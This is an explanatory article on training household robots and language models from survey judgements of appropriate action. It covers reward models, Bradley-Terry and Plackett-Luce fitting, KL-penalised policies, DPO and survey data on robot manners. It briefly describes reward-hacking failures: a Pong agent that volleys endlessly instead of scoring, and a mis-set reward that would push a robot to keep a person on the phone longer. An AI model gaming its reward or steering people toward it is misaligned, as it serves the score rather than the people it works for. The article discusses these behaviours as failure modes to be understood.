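# Training AI agents on human judgements of appropriate action, and how they behave in situations the survey did not cover

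## What does it mean to train an agent on people's judgements of appropriate action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Usually an engineer writes the formula for the reward, for instance one point for every moment that a pole stays balanced on a cart. Nobody has such a formula for good manners, so researchers who want a machine to act appropriately around people use human judgements instead. They show respondents a limited set of situations, have them rank or rate the machine's possible actions in each, fit a scoring function to the answers, and train the machine to score well. The machine, commonly called an agent, can be a robot, a character in a simulation or a language model. After training, it acts in many situations that no respondent saw.

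### A robot and a telephone call

Suppose a household robot has to tell someone that a parcel has arrived, but the person is on the phone. The robot can speak now or wait.

Roboticists have worked for years on when a robot should interrupt or step in. Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, built a mobile robot that predicted when a person was open to interruption. Participants in their user study thought better of the robot's social behaviour when it used the prediction. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes tasks in which the robot has to decide whether to step in without being asked. In some of these tasks the robot should stay out, and in others it should step in because a person is about to make a mistake.

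Reinforcement learning describes the choice with four terms. The state is the information the robot has when it chooses: the person is talking, stands two metres away and faces the window, and the message concerns a parcel. The actions are what the robot can do in that state. The reward is a number that measures how good an action was in that state. The policy is the rule, learned in training, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates all four with a thermostat. Its state is the room temperature, its actions are heater on and heater off, and it earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater at random, but over many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold. The robot's policy might similarly learn to give "wait" a probability of 0.9 while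 the person is talking and 0.1 once she has hung up.

Actions also change the state, so the agent has to take later rewards into account. Suppose speaking during the call earns −2, waiting earns 0, and speaking just after the call earns +1. Training usually discounts later rewards a little, here by a tenth per minute. If the call ends in a minute, waiting and then speaking is worth 0.9, while speaking now is worth −2, so a well-trained policy waits. If the message is that a pan has caught fire, and speaking at once earns +10, a well-trained policy speaks immediately.

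Those numbers are made up, and someone has to supply real ones. The thermostat gets its reward from a thermometer, but no sensor measures rudeness. An engineer could instead write rules, such as never speaking during a call, but she would then have to add exceptions for the fire, for the caller who asked the robot to remind her of a meeting, and so on. Akalin and Loutfi (2021) make roughly this complaint in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, a survey of experiments with physical robots. They write that hand-coded rules take a lot of labour, and that users' needs and preferences keep changing. A deeper obstacle may be that some norms are hard to put into rules. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms,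 which nobody can state precisely even though people agree about instances. Their example is how close to stand to someone in conversation, and when to break into a phone call looks like another. The whole method depends on people being able to judge a case even when they can't write down the rule.

### From the survey to the robot's conduct

The work goes in four steps.

1. Researchers write or film a set of situations, the survey cases, and ask respondents to rank or rate the possible actions in each. One case might read: the person is on a work call, the robot is in the doorway, a parcel has come.
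2. They fit a reward model to the answers. This is a function that takes any situation and any action and returns a score. Fitting it requires an assumption, called a preference model, about how what respondents value turns into the choices they report.
3. They train a policy against the reward model. The agent tries actions, often in simulation, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the actions that score well.
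4. They put the agent to use, where the policy picks its actions and usually nobody is scoring them.

The reward model makes it practical to train an agent on people's judgements. Training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People can't judge all of it, but the reward model, a function fitted to their judgements, can score every moment. It also scores situations the survey did not cover, and those scores look just like the scores for survey cases.

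A survey can cover only a small part of what the agent will meet. If the phone situation is described by twelve yes-or-no features (such as whether the call is about work, the door is closed, a child is asleep or the message is urgent), there are 4,096 versions of it. With five possible actions in each, collecting just one judgement per action would take more than 20,000 judgements, and real situations have more than twelve features. In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 responses from 100 people on 210 domestic situations for a companion robot. They caution that their bank of situations is finite and deliberately constructed, not a representative sample of what happens in homes. Akalin and Loutfi note that human teachers also give feedback less often as training goes on, because they get bored or tired. A larger budget would pay for more cases, but Leibo and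 colleagues point to a long tail of individually unlikely contexts that together make up a large part of social life, and a bigger survey would cover only a little more of that tail.

None of this rules out the method by itself. If judgements follow regular patterns, a few hundred survey cases might be enough to predict judgements in thousands of others. In *Mind Your Manners!* (2020), crowdworkers rated the actions of a household robot in computer-generated scenes. They found it more appropriate for the robot to start a conversation when it was close to the person, and their ratings also depended strongly on whether it faced the group. A reward model can apply such patterns to rooms it has no data on. But if no survey case includes a telephone, the model might give a high rating to a robot that comes close to someone on a call, faces them and starts talking.

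### Judging an action and demonstrating it

Respondents in these surveys judge actions without performing them. Researchers could instead have people demonstrate the behaviour, then train the agent to copy it or infer a reward function from it (inverse reinforcement learning). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list the difficulties in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations, and people often do not demonstrate what they would prefer a machine to do. The method also needs skilled demonstrators, and the agent struggles to outperform them.

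The last difficulty is probably the worst one for manners. Someone who wants to tell a housemate about a parcel while she is on the phone might mouth the word "parcel" or touch her shoulder. The robot may have no lips, and she may not want it to touch her.

Sometimes nobody can demonstrate the behaviour an agent should learn, but people can still recognise it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by watching pairs of short clips and saying which looked better. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The researchers supplied the judgements themselves, so this was not a survey of the public.

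Judgements also have a drawback, because people rank only the actions on the list. If the list offers speaking and waiting, but the best action would be to leave a note on the table, the ranking will not include it.

### Appropriate, preferred and right

Leibo and colleagues describe appropriateness as what guides individual action by prescribing or forbidding certain conduct, dress, speech or behaviour. It depends on context and role (people act differently with friends than in the office), and it changes over time. An agent's action is appropriate to the degree that people judge it fitting in a given social situation.

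What is appropriate can differ from what people like. Norms often require people to act against their own preferences, for example by returning a lost wallet full of money (Leibo and colleagues). Several actions can also be appropriate at once, and people then choose among them by personal preference. In one case that Xu and colleagues put to respondents, a robot had a low battery and a task due in about 25 minutes. Of 17 respondents, 12 marked quiet companionship as appropriate, but only one put it first. Of the 16 who gave a valid first choice, 11 wanted the robot to go and charge. So a survey that asks what is appropriate and a survey that asks what people would choose can yield different rewards from the same respondents. Different people can also judge the same robot action differently in the same situation, an observation that *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) takes as its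 starting point.

People can judge an action appropriate even when it is morally wrong. Leibo and colleagues deny that appropriateness maps neatly onto moral rightness, and they cite slavery, which involved conduct that people at the time considered appropriate. A household robot might pick up something milder. If everyone in a family found it fine to interrupt the au pair's calls but rude to interrupt the father's, a robot trained perfectly on their answers would interrupt the au pair but not the father, and its training would have worked as designed.

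### From a chat room to language models

The idea of using people's reactions to guide a social agent is older than deep learning. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues placed a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world, and let any user there reward or punish it from May to October 2000. Every few minutes, Cobot either stayed silent or took one of eight other actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other, or starting a word game called a roll call. This decision resembles the household robot's choice between waiting and speaking.

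In those five months Cobot took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Most users gave very few, and for most of them the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random. One user, who gave 594, clearly liked roll calls, and the policy learned for that user chose them with probability 0.99. The average reward fell over the period. Isbell and colleagues attribute this to novelty wearing off and to satisfied users no longer bothering to respond. If they are right, average reward can fall without users becoming less satisfied, which makes it a problematic measure of success.

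Cobot learned from live reactions rather than a survey. Two later developments brought the method closer to its current form. In TAMER, people scored an agent's actions as it acted, and the system learned a reward model from the scores. Lambert counts TAMER among the first approaches to resemble the modern one. Then in 2011, two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons instead of numerical rewards, according to Kaufmann and colleagues.

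Christiano and colleagues scaled this up to deep neural networks. Their respondents, mostly contractors, watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and said which clip was better. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

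The same paper reports some runs in which a program stood in for the human judges and all the comparisons came from the start of training. The agents did poorly. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely. Its reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A survey that closes before training begins could lead to the same problem, because it also collects no judgements later in training. However, Pong is very different from a kitchen, and experiments would be needed to show how far the result carries over.

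Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues extended the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They took a version of GPT-2, an early language model, and asked paid labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a text. After training on 5,000 such choices for each style, the new model produced writing that labellers preferred to the original's about 86% of the time. OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022, with a reward model trained on some 33,000 prompts, and ChatGPT used the same method with slight changes. Developers have since begun using feedback from AI judges as well as people, as *CAMEL* (2026) recounts. Lambert now describes human feedback as one part of a longer training process that also includes imitating good answers and rewarding answers that a program can check.

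The four terms change somewhat for a language model. The state is typically the user's prompt, the action is the entire reply, and the exchange ends there, so the reply doesn't lead to a new state as the robot's waiting does. The starting points differ more, because the thermostat begins with a random policy and a language model begins with what it learned from human text. Leibo and colleagues observe that such a model already has the information that a sweet wrapper is less likely to belong to someone than a mobile phone is, so nobody needs to teach it such facts one by one. A language model's good conduct in an unseen situation may therefore owe little to the judgements it was trained on, and applying results from one kind of agent to another requires care.

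### Three ways to go wrong

If the finished robot talks over someone's call, the reason may be that the survey answers did not express what people want. A respondent who reads one line about a parcel may tick "tell her", but feel differently when they are on a call with a client themselves.

Training can also fail to capture sound answers. The reward model might give high scores to short messages because respondents liked brevity, and the policy might then learn to speak in single words throughout every call. Ziegler and colleagues distinguish this failure from the previous one. They warn that when the same labellers both train and test a model, a good result shows that the model fits those labellers' judgements, but not that the judgements capture what anyone really cares about.

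The answers may also have been sound and captured by training, but the situation may have been new. The person is on a video call with earphones in, listening silently, while every caller in the survey was speaking aloud. The researchers would have needed a survey case with a silent caller, or a reward model that had learned from the other cases which features of a call make interrupting it rude. More careful questions or a closer fit to the answers would not have helped.

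## How do rankings become a reward and then a policy?

In the survey case where the person is on a work call and a parcel has arrived, ten respondents compare two actions, and eight prefer waiting to speaking. Researchers have to turn those answers into a score for each action, then turn the scores into a probability that the robot waits. This case is small enough to do the whole computation by hand.

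### From choices to scores

Most researchers start from the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes its original form, in which every item has a positive strength. The probability that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If waiting has strength 4 and speaking has strength 1, a respondent picks waiting with probability 4/5.

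Machine-learning researchers write the strength as the exponential of a reward, so that the reward can be any number, positive or negative:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)}}{e^{r(s,a)} + e^{r(s,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,b)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ and $b$ are actions, and $r$ is the reward. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

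The formula uses one reward for everyone, so it treats the two people's choice of speaking as random variation around a shared preference, whether they misread the question or like to hear about parcels immediately.

To fit the reward, researchers look for the values that make the observed answers most probable. In practice they minimise a loss, which adds up one term for each answer:

$$L(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(s,a_{\text{chosen}}) - r(s,a_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

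If $d$ is the gap between waiting and speaking, the loss on the ten answers is $-8 \log \sigma(d) - 2 \log \sigma(-d)$. The loss is 6.93 when $d = 0$ and 6.49 when $d = 3$. Its minimum is 5.00, where $\sigma(d) = 0.8$ and $d = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. The loss can't reach zero because the answers are split eight to two, and no value of $d$ predicts all ten with certainty.

If all ten respondents had chosen waiting, a larger gap would always have lowered the loss, so no finite value would be best. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the general condition for a fixed list of items: the comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Surveys of manners will often fail this condition because everyone agrees that some actions are rude. One remedy is to penalise large values in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues did this, adjusting the penalty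 to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that raters make some mistakes however obvious the better option is. The predicted share for waiting then becomes $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(d)$, and setting it to 0.8 gives a gap of $\ln 5$, about 1.61. This assumption widens the gap even though the ten answers are the same. Other preference models change the reward in other ways, which a later section covers.

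So far each action has had its own number. To cover unsurveyed situations too, researchers fit a single function, usually a neural network. For a language model, they often start from the model and add a final layer that outputs one number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Statisticians have worked out how reliably the Bradley-Terry model recovers the strengths of a list of players, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cautions that these results do not carry over directly when one network scores every prompt and reply.

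### Rankings and ratings

Suppose the list also offers leaving a note, and respondents rank all three actions. The Plackett-Luce model extends the formula by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The respondent picks a favourite from the whole list, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. For $K$ actions in the order $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_K$, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(a_1, a_2, \dots, a_K \mid s) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(s,a_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(s,a_j)}}$$

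If waiting has a strength of 4, the note 3 and speaking 1, a respondent ranks waiting first with probability 4/8, then the note ahead of speaking with probability 3/4. Multiplying these gives the full ranking a probability of 0.375. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of each respondent's ranking, summed over respondents. With only two actions, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

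In this model, the odds of waiting over speaking stay at 4 to 1 regardless of which other actions are on the list. That is hard to believe when two actions are close substitutes. If the third option were "wait, and blink a small light", it would probably take most of its first-place rankings from waiting and few from speaking.

Many surveys ask for ratings on a scale instead. Researchers can convert these to preferences by keeping only the order, so that a 4 for waiting and a 2 for speaking count as one preference for waiting. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that ratings can't be recovered from pairwise preferences. The conversion loses the size of the difference, though they doubt whether people can convey that size reliably.

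Researchers can instead fit the reward to the ratings themselves, by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and the given score. Christiano and colleagues tested this against learning from comparisons. A program supplied the true reward in place of human ratings, so the test measures how easy the two kinds of data are to fit. Comparisons worked much better for simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. In Atari games, neither approach was consistently ahead. The researchers preferred comparisons mainly because people gave them more consistently than scores.

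Ratings can show how appropriate an action is in one situation compared with another, which a ranking within each situation can't. If a respondent rates waiting 5 during a work call and 2 during a fire, she is indicating that waiting is more appropriate during the call, provided she uses the scale the same way both times.

### What the answers do not fix

The ten answers determine only the gap of 1.39 between the two rewards. Rewards of 1.39 for waiting and 0 for speaking fit the answers as well as 101.39 and 100, because the formula contains only the difference. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same amount $f(s)$ to the reward of every action in a situation leaves the predicted rankings unchanged. The amount can differ between situations.

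Among equally good solutions, researchers pick one by convention, for instance by making the average reward zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains that such a convention is enough only if the comparisons form a connected graph, meaning that a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. A survey in which people only compare actions within the same situation does not produce such a graph. With 210 situations, as in the companion-robot survey by Xu and colleagues, the graph would have at least 210 separate pieces, each with its own free constant.

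A reward model will still assign numbers to all of them. It may give waiting during a work call 2.1 and waiting during dinner 0.4, and someone might conclude that the first is more appropriate. *ResponseRank* gives a parallel from language models. If people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, the data provide no basis for comparing rewards across the two.

A shared reward function does not remove the problem. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which is "the door is closed". That feature has the same value for both actions, so its weight cancels out of every comparison and can't be determined from the answers. The answers can determine the weight of a combination such as "the door is closed and the robot speaks", which is enough to choose between speaking and waiting behind a closed door, but not to tell whether it is better for the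 robot to be near closed doors at all.

The size of a gap reflects how consistently people chose. If eight of ten respondents would rather the robot did not hum while dusting, and eight of ten would rather it did not interrupt a call to a doctor, both gaps are ln 4, even if people would mind the interruption much more. Researchers would have to ask a different question to measure that difference.

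### From scores to a policy

The obvious next step is to choose the policy with the highest average reward. For language models, researchers usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is typically the agent as it was before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward when the agent picks its actions with policy $\pi$. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the actions the agent takes. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the agent near the behaviour on which the reward model is accurate (see the later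 section on over-optimisation) and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

$Z(s)$ is the sum of the terms over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(s)$, and the last term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective.

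In the phone call example, suppose the reference policy is uniform, so it waits half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. A robot that follows this policy gets an objective of 0.69. A robot that always waits gets twice the average reward, but the penalty reduces its objective to 0.69 as well. The objective reaches its maximum, 0.92, when the robot waits 80% of the time, which is also the share of respondents who chose waiting.

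That match no longer holds if $\beta$ changes. With two actions, the robot's odds of waiting equal the reference odds times the respondents' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. The respondents' odds here are 4 to 1. Halving $\beta$ squares them to 16 to 1, so the robot waits 94% of the time.

| $\beta$ | Reference waits 50% of the time | Reference waits 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 18% |
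| 1 | 80% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 64% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| no penalty | 100% | 100% |

*How often the trained robot waits when eight of ten respondents prefer waiting.*

Every entry in the table uses the same reward, which fits the survey perfectly. So even when opinion is split and the reward model has no errors, the agent can make nearly the same choice every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show this for language models in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The policy reproduces the split only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference is uniform. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, a 70% majority becomes more than 99%. Without a penalty, even a 51% majority makes the agent choose the same way every time.

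The right-hand column shows the opposite error. If the untrained robot speaks nine times in ten, then at $\beta = 1$ the trained robot still speaks more often than it waits, although most respondents wanted it to wait. This column may be closer to a language model's situation. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of replies from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference policy often favoured one reply almost completely. The reward model, trained on people's comparisons of chatbot replies, favoured the two replies much more evenly. They suspect reply length is the cause, because the probability of a reply shrinks with every word.

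Xiao and colleagues think it is a fault if the agent nearly always follows the majority. In their example, a restaurant chain asks a language model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, and needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. An example from Rafailov and colleagues supports the opposite view. If half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to assert it in half of its answers.

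The parcel looks more like the second example. If the next caller resembles a randomly chosen respondent, a robot that always waits does what that person prefers 80% of the time. A robot that waits 80% of the time does so only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because it sometimes interrupts people who don't want to be interrupted and sometimes fails to tell people who want to know. Reproducing the split makes sense for an agent that is supposed to report opinions, but less for one that has to act on them. A stronger objection to always waiting is that the two dissenters might have something in common. If both are waiting for medicine, the robot should tell them, and it can learn that only if the description of the situation mentions the medicine.

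Xiao and colleagues also tried a remedy that replaces the pull towards the reference policy with a bonus for varied answers. In theory the agent then reproduces the split exactly. The plain version made OPT-1.3B produce meaningless text, so they applied the bonus only to replies that were reasonably likely under the reference policy. This cut the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, but these figures don't show that the new policy matched people's preferences any better. They concede that a $\beta$ other than 1 can help when the reward model is imperfect, because it rescales badly calibrated rewards.

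### One choice or a sequence of choices

So far, the agent makes one choice and the episode ends. Researchers call this setting a bandit, after a slot machine with several arms where one pull doesn't affect the next. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the undetermined constants don't change the best policy in this setting, because they raise or lower the reward for every action in a situation equally.

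The constants do matter for a household robot, because its choices affect which situation comes next. Suppose that during a call waiting scores 1.39 and speaking 0, and that after the call speaking scores 1.39 and waiting 0. Speaking ends the episode, and a reward one minute later counts for nine tenths as much. Waiting during the call and speaking a minute later, once it is over, is worth 1.39 + 0.9 × 1.39, or 2.64, while speaking at once is worth 0, so the robot waits.

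If we subtract 5 from both scores after the call, the reward model predicts every survey answer exactly as well as before. But waiting and then speaking is now worth about −1.86, so a robot that maximises this reward interrupts the call. If we instead add 5 to both scores during the call, the robot gains reward for every extra minute the person spends on the phone, which gives it an incentive to keep her there. The usual convention of setting the average reward in every situation to zero doesn't solve this problem, because it amounts to assuming that all situations are equally good.

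Wirth and colleagues make the general point that a preference between two actions holds only in the situation where someone stated it, and can't be traded off against preferences in other situations. One way around this is to ask respondents to judge the long-term result of each action, so that the agent can take the preferred action in every situation. But respondents would then have to predict what the robot will do afterwards and how the person will react, which is hard when they have never met the robot.

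Another way is to have people compare clips of behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues did. They applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of the rewards over each clip. The clips generally started from different states, so the comparisons also linked one state to another. Wirth and colleagues, writing in the same year, knew of no algorithm that could handle such comparisons, which are difficult because a viewer may prefer a clip for its starting point rather than for what the agent did. The simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues still learned well. Their raters were judging progress on one clearly described task, such as running forward, and it is less obvious that people could compare a clip of a phone call with a clip of a family dinner.

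With longer clips, the algorithm also has to infer which moment led to the viewer's preference. If the robot enters, waits, coughs and leaves, and the viewer prefers the other clip, any of those four actions might be the reason.

The more often the robot chooses an action during a call, the more likely it also is to interrupt at some point. Eight out of ten respondents wanted it to wait, but a policy that waits 80% of the time would interrupt about 89% of ten-minute calls if the robot drew a new action every minute. The chance of staying silent throughout is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11%. Even the 94% policy would interrupt about 45% of such calls. To avoid this, developers would have to train on whole calls, or have the robot decide once and keep to its decision.

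The agent's own actions can also lead to situations that would not occur to anyone writing a survey. If it chooses one of five actions each minute, there are nearly ten million different ways to spend ten minutes. A robot that has learned to wait, for example, may have been standing silently in the doorway for twenty minutes, and what it should do next depends on that history. No respondent judged this case, because it arises only once a robot behaves this way.

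Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by collecting judgements while the agent learned. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy acting randomly at the start, and the rest came from the agent's behaviour as it trained. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, they got the agent that played endless volleys in Pong. A one-step agent doesn't create new situations for itself in this way, but its users can still present it with some.

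### Training the policy directly

Researchers can also skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the solution above and solve it for the reward:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

The last term is hard to compute, since it sums over every possible action, and for a language model that means every possible reply. But it is the same for all actions in a situation, so it cancels when two rewards enter the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference:

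$$L(\pi) = -\sum \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_{\text{chosen}} \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{\text{chosen}} \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_{\text{rejected}} \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{\text{rejected}} \mid s)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of chosen actions relative to rejected ones, and changes the policy most where it currently ranks them in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says DPO makes training simpler and more stable because it needs neither a reward model nor a reinforcement learning algorithm. A version of DPO for full rankings uses the Plackett-Luce formula.

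For the ten answers about the parcel, DPO produces the same policy as before. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that waits 94% of the time has an implied reward gap of 0.5 × ln 16, which is ln 4. So DPO exaggerates the majority view when opinion is split as much as training with a reward model does.

The two methods can differ when the agent meets situations that people have not judged. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers can test a separate reward model on its own and use it to score unlabelled episodes while the agent practises. DPO in its basic form learns only from the pairs people judged. Rafailov and colleagues ran an initial test of whether this makes DPO perform worse on new material. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts from human comparisons, then gave them news articles. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summary better than the reference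 summary 36% of the time. The figure was 26% for a model trained with a reward model and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even though that model had also practised on additional unlabelled posts. The test covered only one change of subject and models of at most six billion parameters, and the researchers called for a fuller study.

Both methods depend on what the reference policy already does. If it never leaves a note on the table, the penalised solution multiplies zero by the exponential of the reward, so the robot will never leave a note, however highly respondents rank doing so. In DPO the same zero appears in the denominator, so the implied reward is undefined, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out.

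## What do the surveys contain, and how far do respondents agree?

Eight of the ten invented respondents in the parcel survey agreed. Respondents in real surveys about robots tend to agree less. In a questionnaire from September 2026, the most popular action in each situation was, on average, the first choice of about half the respondents. Researchers have to decide what the robot should do for the other half, and for people who never answered.

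### Rating a robot in a living room

*Mind Your Manners!* introduced MANNERS-DB, a dataset whose respondents looked at a computer-generated picture of a living room with a Pepper robot in it. The robot might be alone or with up to nine people, two of them children, and an animal. Some people might be standing in a group and others sitting on the sofa, and music might be playing. A circle around the robot or an arrow pointing away from it showed where the robot would act.

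Respondents then rated eight actions from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Seven were the same for every picture: vacuuming, mopping, and carrying warm food, cold food, drinks, small objects or big objects. The eighth was picking things up if the picture had a circle, and starting a conversation if it had an arrow. The researchers count the circle and arrow versions separately, making 16 actions. Respondents also said whether the picture contained a child or an animal, to show that they had looked at it, and gave reasons for their ratings. One wrote, "There is a person in the way. Only starting conversation is appropriate."

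A program generated the scenes by choosing the number of people, their positions and the other features uniformly at random. The scenes therefore cover a wide range of distances and orientations, but their mix is unlike that in a home, where one visitor is more common than nine. The researchers asked for 15 respondents per scene. *GRACE* (2024), which combines a language model's predictions with people's explanations, reuses the data and reports 11,050 annotations for 750 scenes, or nearly 15 per scene.

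Respondents gave seven of the eight actions along an arrow higher ratings the further the robot was from a group. Distance mattered most for vacuuming, mopping and carrying big objects, which also got their best ratings when the robot and the nearest person faced away from each other. To the researchers' surprise, respondents rated the eighth action, starting a conversation, highest in the "intimate zone", where people normally touch, and steadily lower as the robot got further away. Earlier studies had found that people want a robot they have just met to stay further back. The results may differ because these respondents were looking at a picture, with no robot in front of them, but nobody tested this.

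The researchers also trained neural networks to predict the ratings from 29 numbers describing each scene. These networks are reward models as described in earlier sections, though nobody used them to train a robot's policy. A home robot might have to learn about new actions one after another, and a network tends to overwrite earlier learning when it learns something new. To measure this effect, the researchers trained some networks on all 16 actions at once, some on the circle actions followed by the arrow actions, and some on one action at a time. They compared an ordinary network with a Bayesian one, which keeps an estimate of the uncertainty in each weight and makes smaller changes to weights with low uncertainty.

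On 100 test scenes, the ordinary network had a typical error of 0.46 points when it learned everything at once, 0.60 in two stages and 0.97 in sixteen. The Bayesian network's errors were 0.48, 0.53 and 0.63. In the sixteen-stage version each action had an eighth as many training examples, so forgetting explains only part of the increase in error. But the Bayesian network lost much less accuracy than the ordinary one with the same data.

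The error of half a point on a five-point scale looks small partly because the researchers appear to have compared the predictions with each scene's average rating. Single ratings of the same scene vary by far more than half a point.

### Choosing among eighteen behaviours

The companion-robot survey by Xu and colleagues at Xdream Robotics used short texts in Chinese instead of pictures. About half of its 210 scenarios describe only the present moment. The others add something that happened earlier, a task the robot has to do soon, or both. A list below each text gave the behaviours that were feasible in that situation, out of 18 in total. The 18 include offering comfort, glancing at the person, keeping quiet company, exploring nearby, going to charge, retreating, and deferring a command.

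For each scenario, respondents marked the behaviours that fitted the situation and those that did not, and picked one as their first choice. They could leave other behaviours unmarked. The standard form had 40 scenarios, some attention checks, and one scenario that appeared twice. Each scenario received 12 to 28 responses from the pool of 100 people.

On average, the most popular behaviour in a scenario got 51.5% of the first choices. Merging the 18 behaviours into seven categories raises the figure to 63.9%, so part of the disagreement is between similar behaviours, such as "quiet companionship" and "passive presence". Xu and colleagues also wrote many scenarios to be contestable. They made a table of situational cues and the kinds of behaviour each supports, then favoured situations in which several kinds were plausible. If a user is upset but busy, for example, the robot could reasonably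 offer comfort or stay quiet. People would probably agree more about ordinary situations.

Respondents also agree more about what is acceptable than about what is best. Xu and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5.6-sol to answer the same questions in 16 personas and took its most common answer in each scenario. That answer matched a respondent's first choice only 41.0% of the time, but respondents had marked it appropriate 81.5% and inappropriate 11.7% of the time. It is therefore easier for a robot to avoid rude behaviour than to guess each person's favourite. But the robot still has to take the situation into account. When the behaviours that were most popular overall were applied regardless of scenario, respondents explicitly rejected them 44.7% of the time, compared with 37.3% for behaviours chosen at random.

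Some of the disagreement may arise because individuals answer inconsistently. When respondents saw a scenario a second time, 43 made the same first choice and 56 made a different one. That is a 43% match, while the most popular behaviour in each scenario accounts for 49% of all first choices. The comparison is rough, since each respondent's answer also helps determine which behaviour is most popular. In 63 of the 4,000 responses, respondents marked their own first choice as inappropriate. Xu and colleagues caution that one repeated question per person is not enough to distinguish inattention from preferences that vary. Still, the inconsistency suggests that a single answer is weak evidence of what someone wants.

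Language models would be cheaper than human respondents, but their answers vary less. For equal numbers of responses, people gave 4.68 different first choices per scenario, compared with 2.06 to 3.46 for seven language models, each answering in 16 personas. All seven models also chose quiet presence more often, in 17.9% to 32.6% of cases, compared with 15.4% for people, so a robot trained on their answers might be more withdrawn than its users would like. These results apply to the prompts and personas tested, and other prompts might produce more variety.

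### A reliable average of people who disagree

*Mind Your Manners!* describes its respondents' agreement as high, and some of its coefficients look high. For vacuuming inside the circle, the averaged ratings have a reliability of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, but the correlation between any two respondents' ratings is only 0.32.

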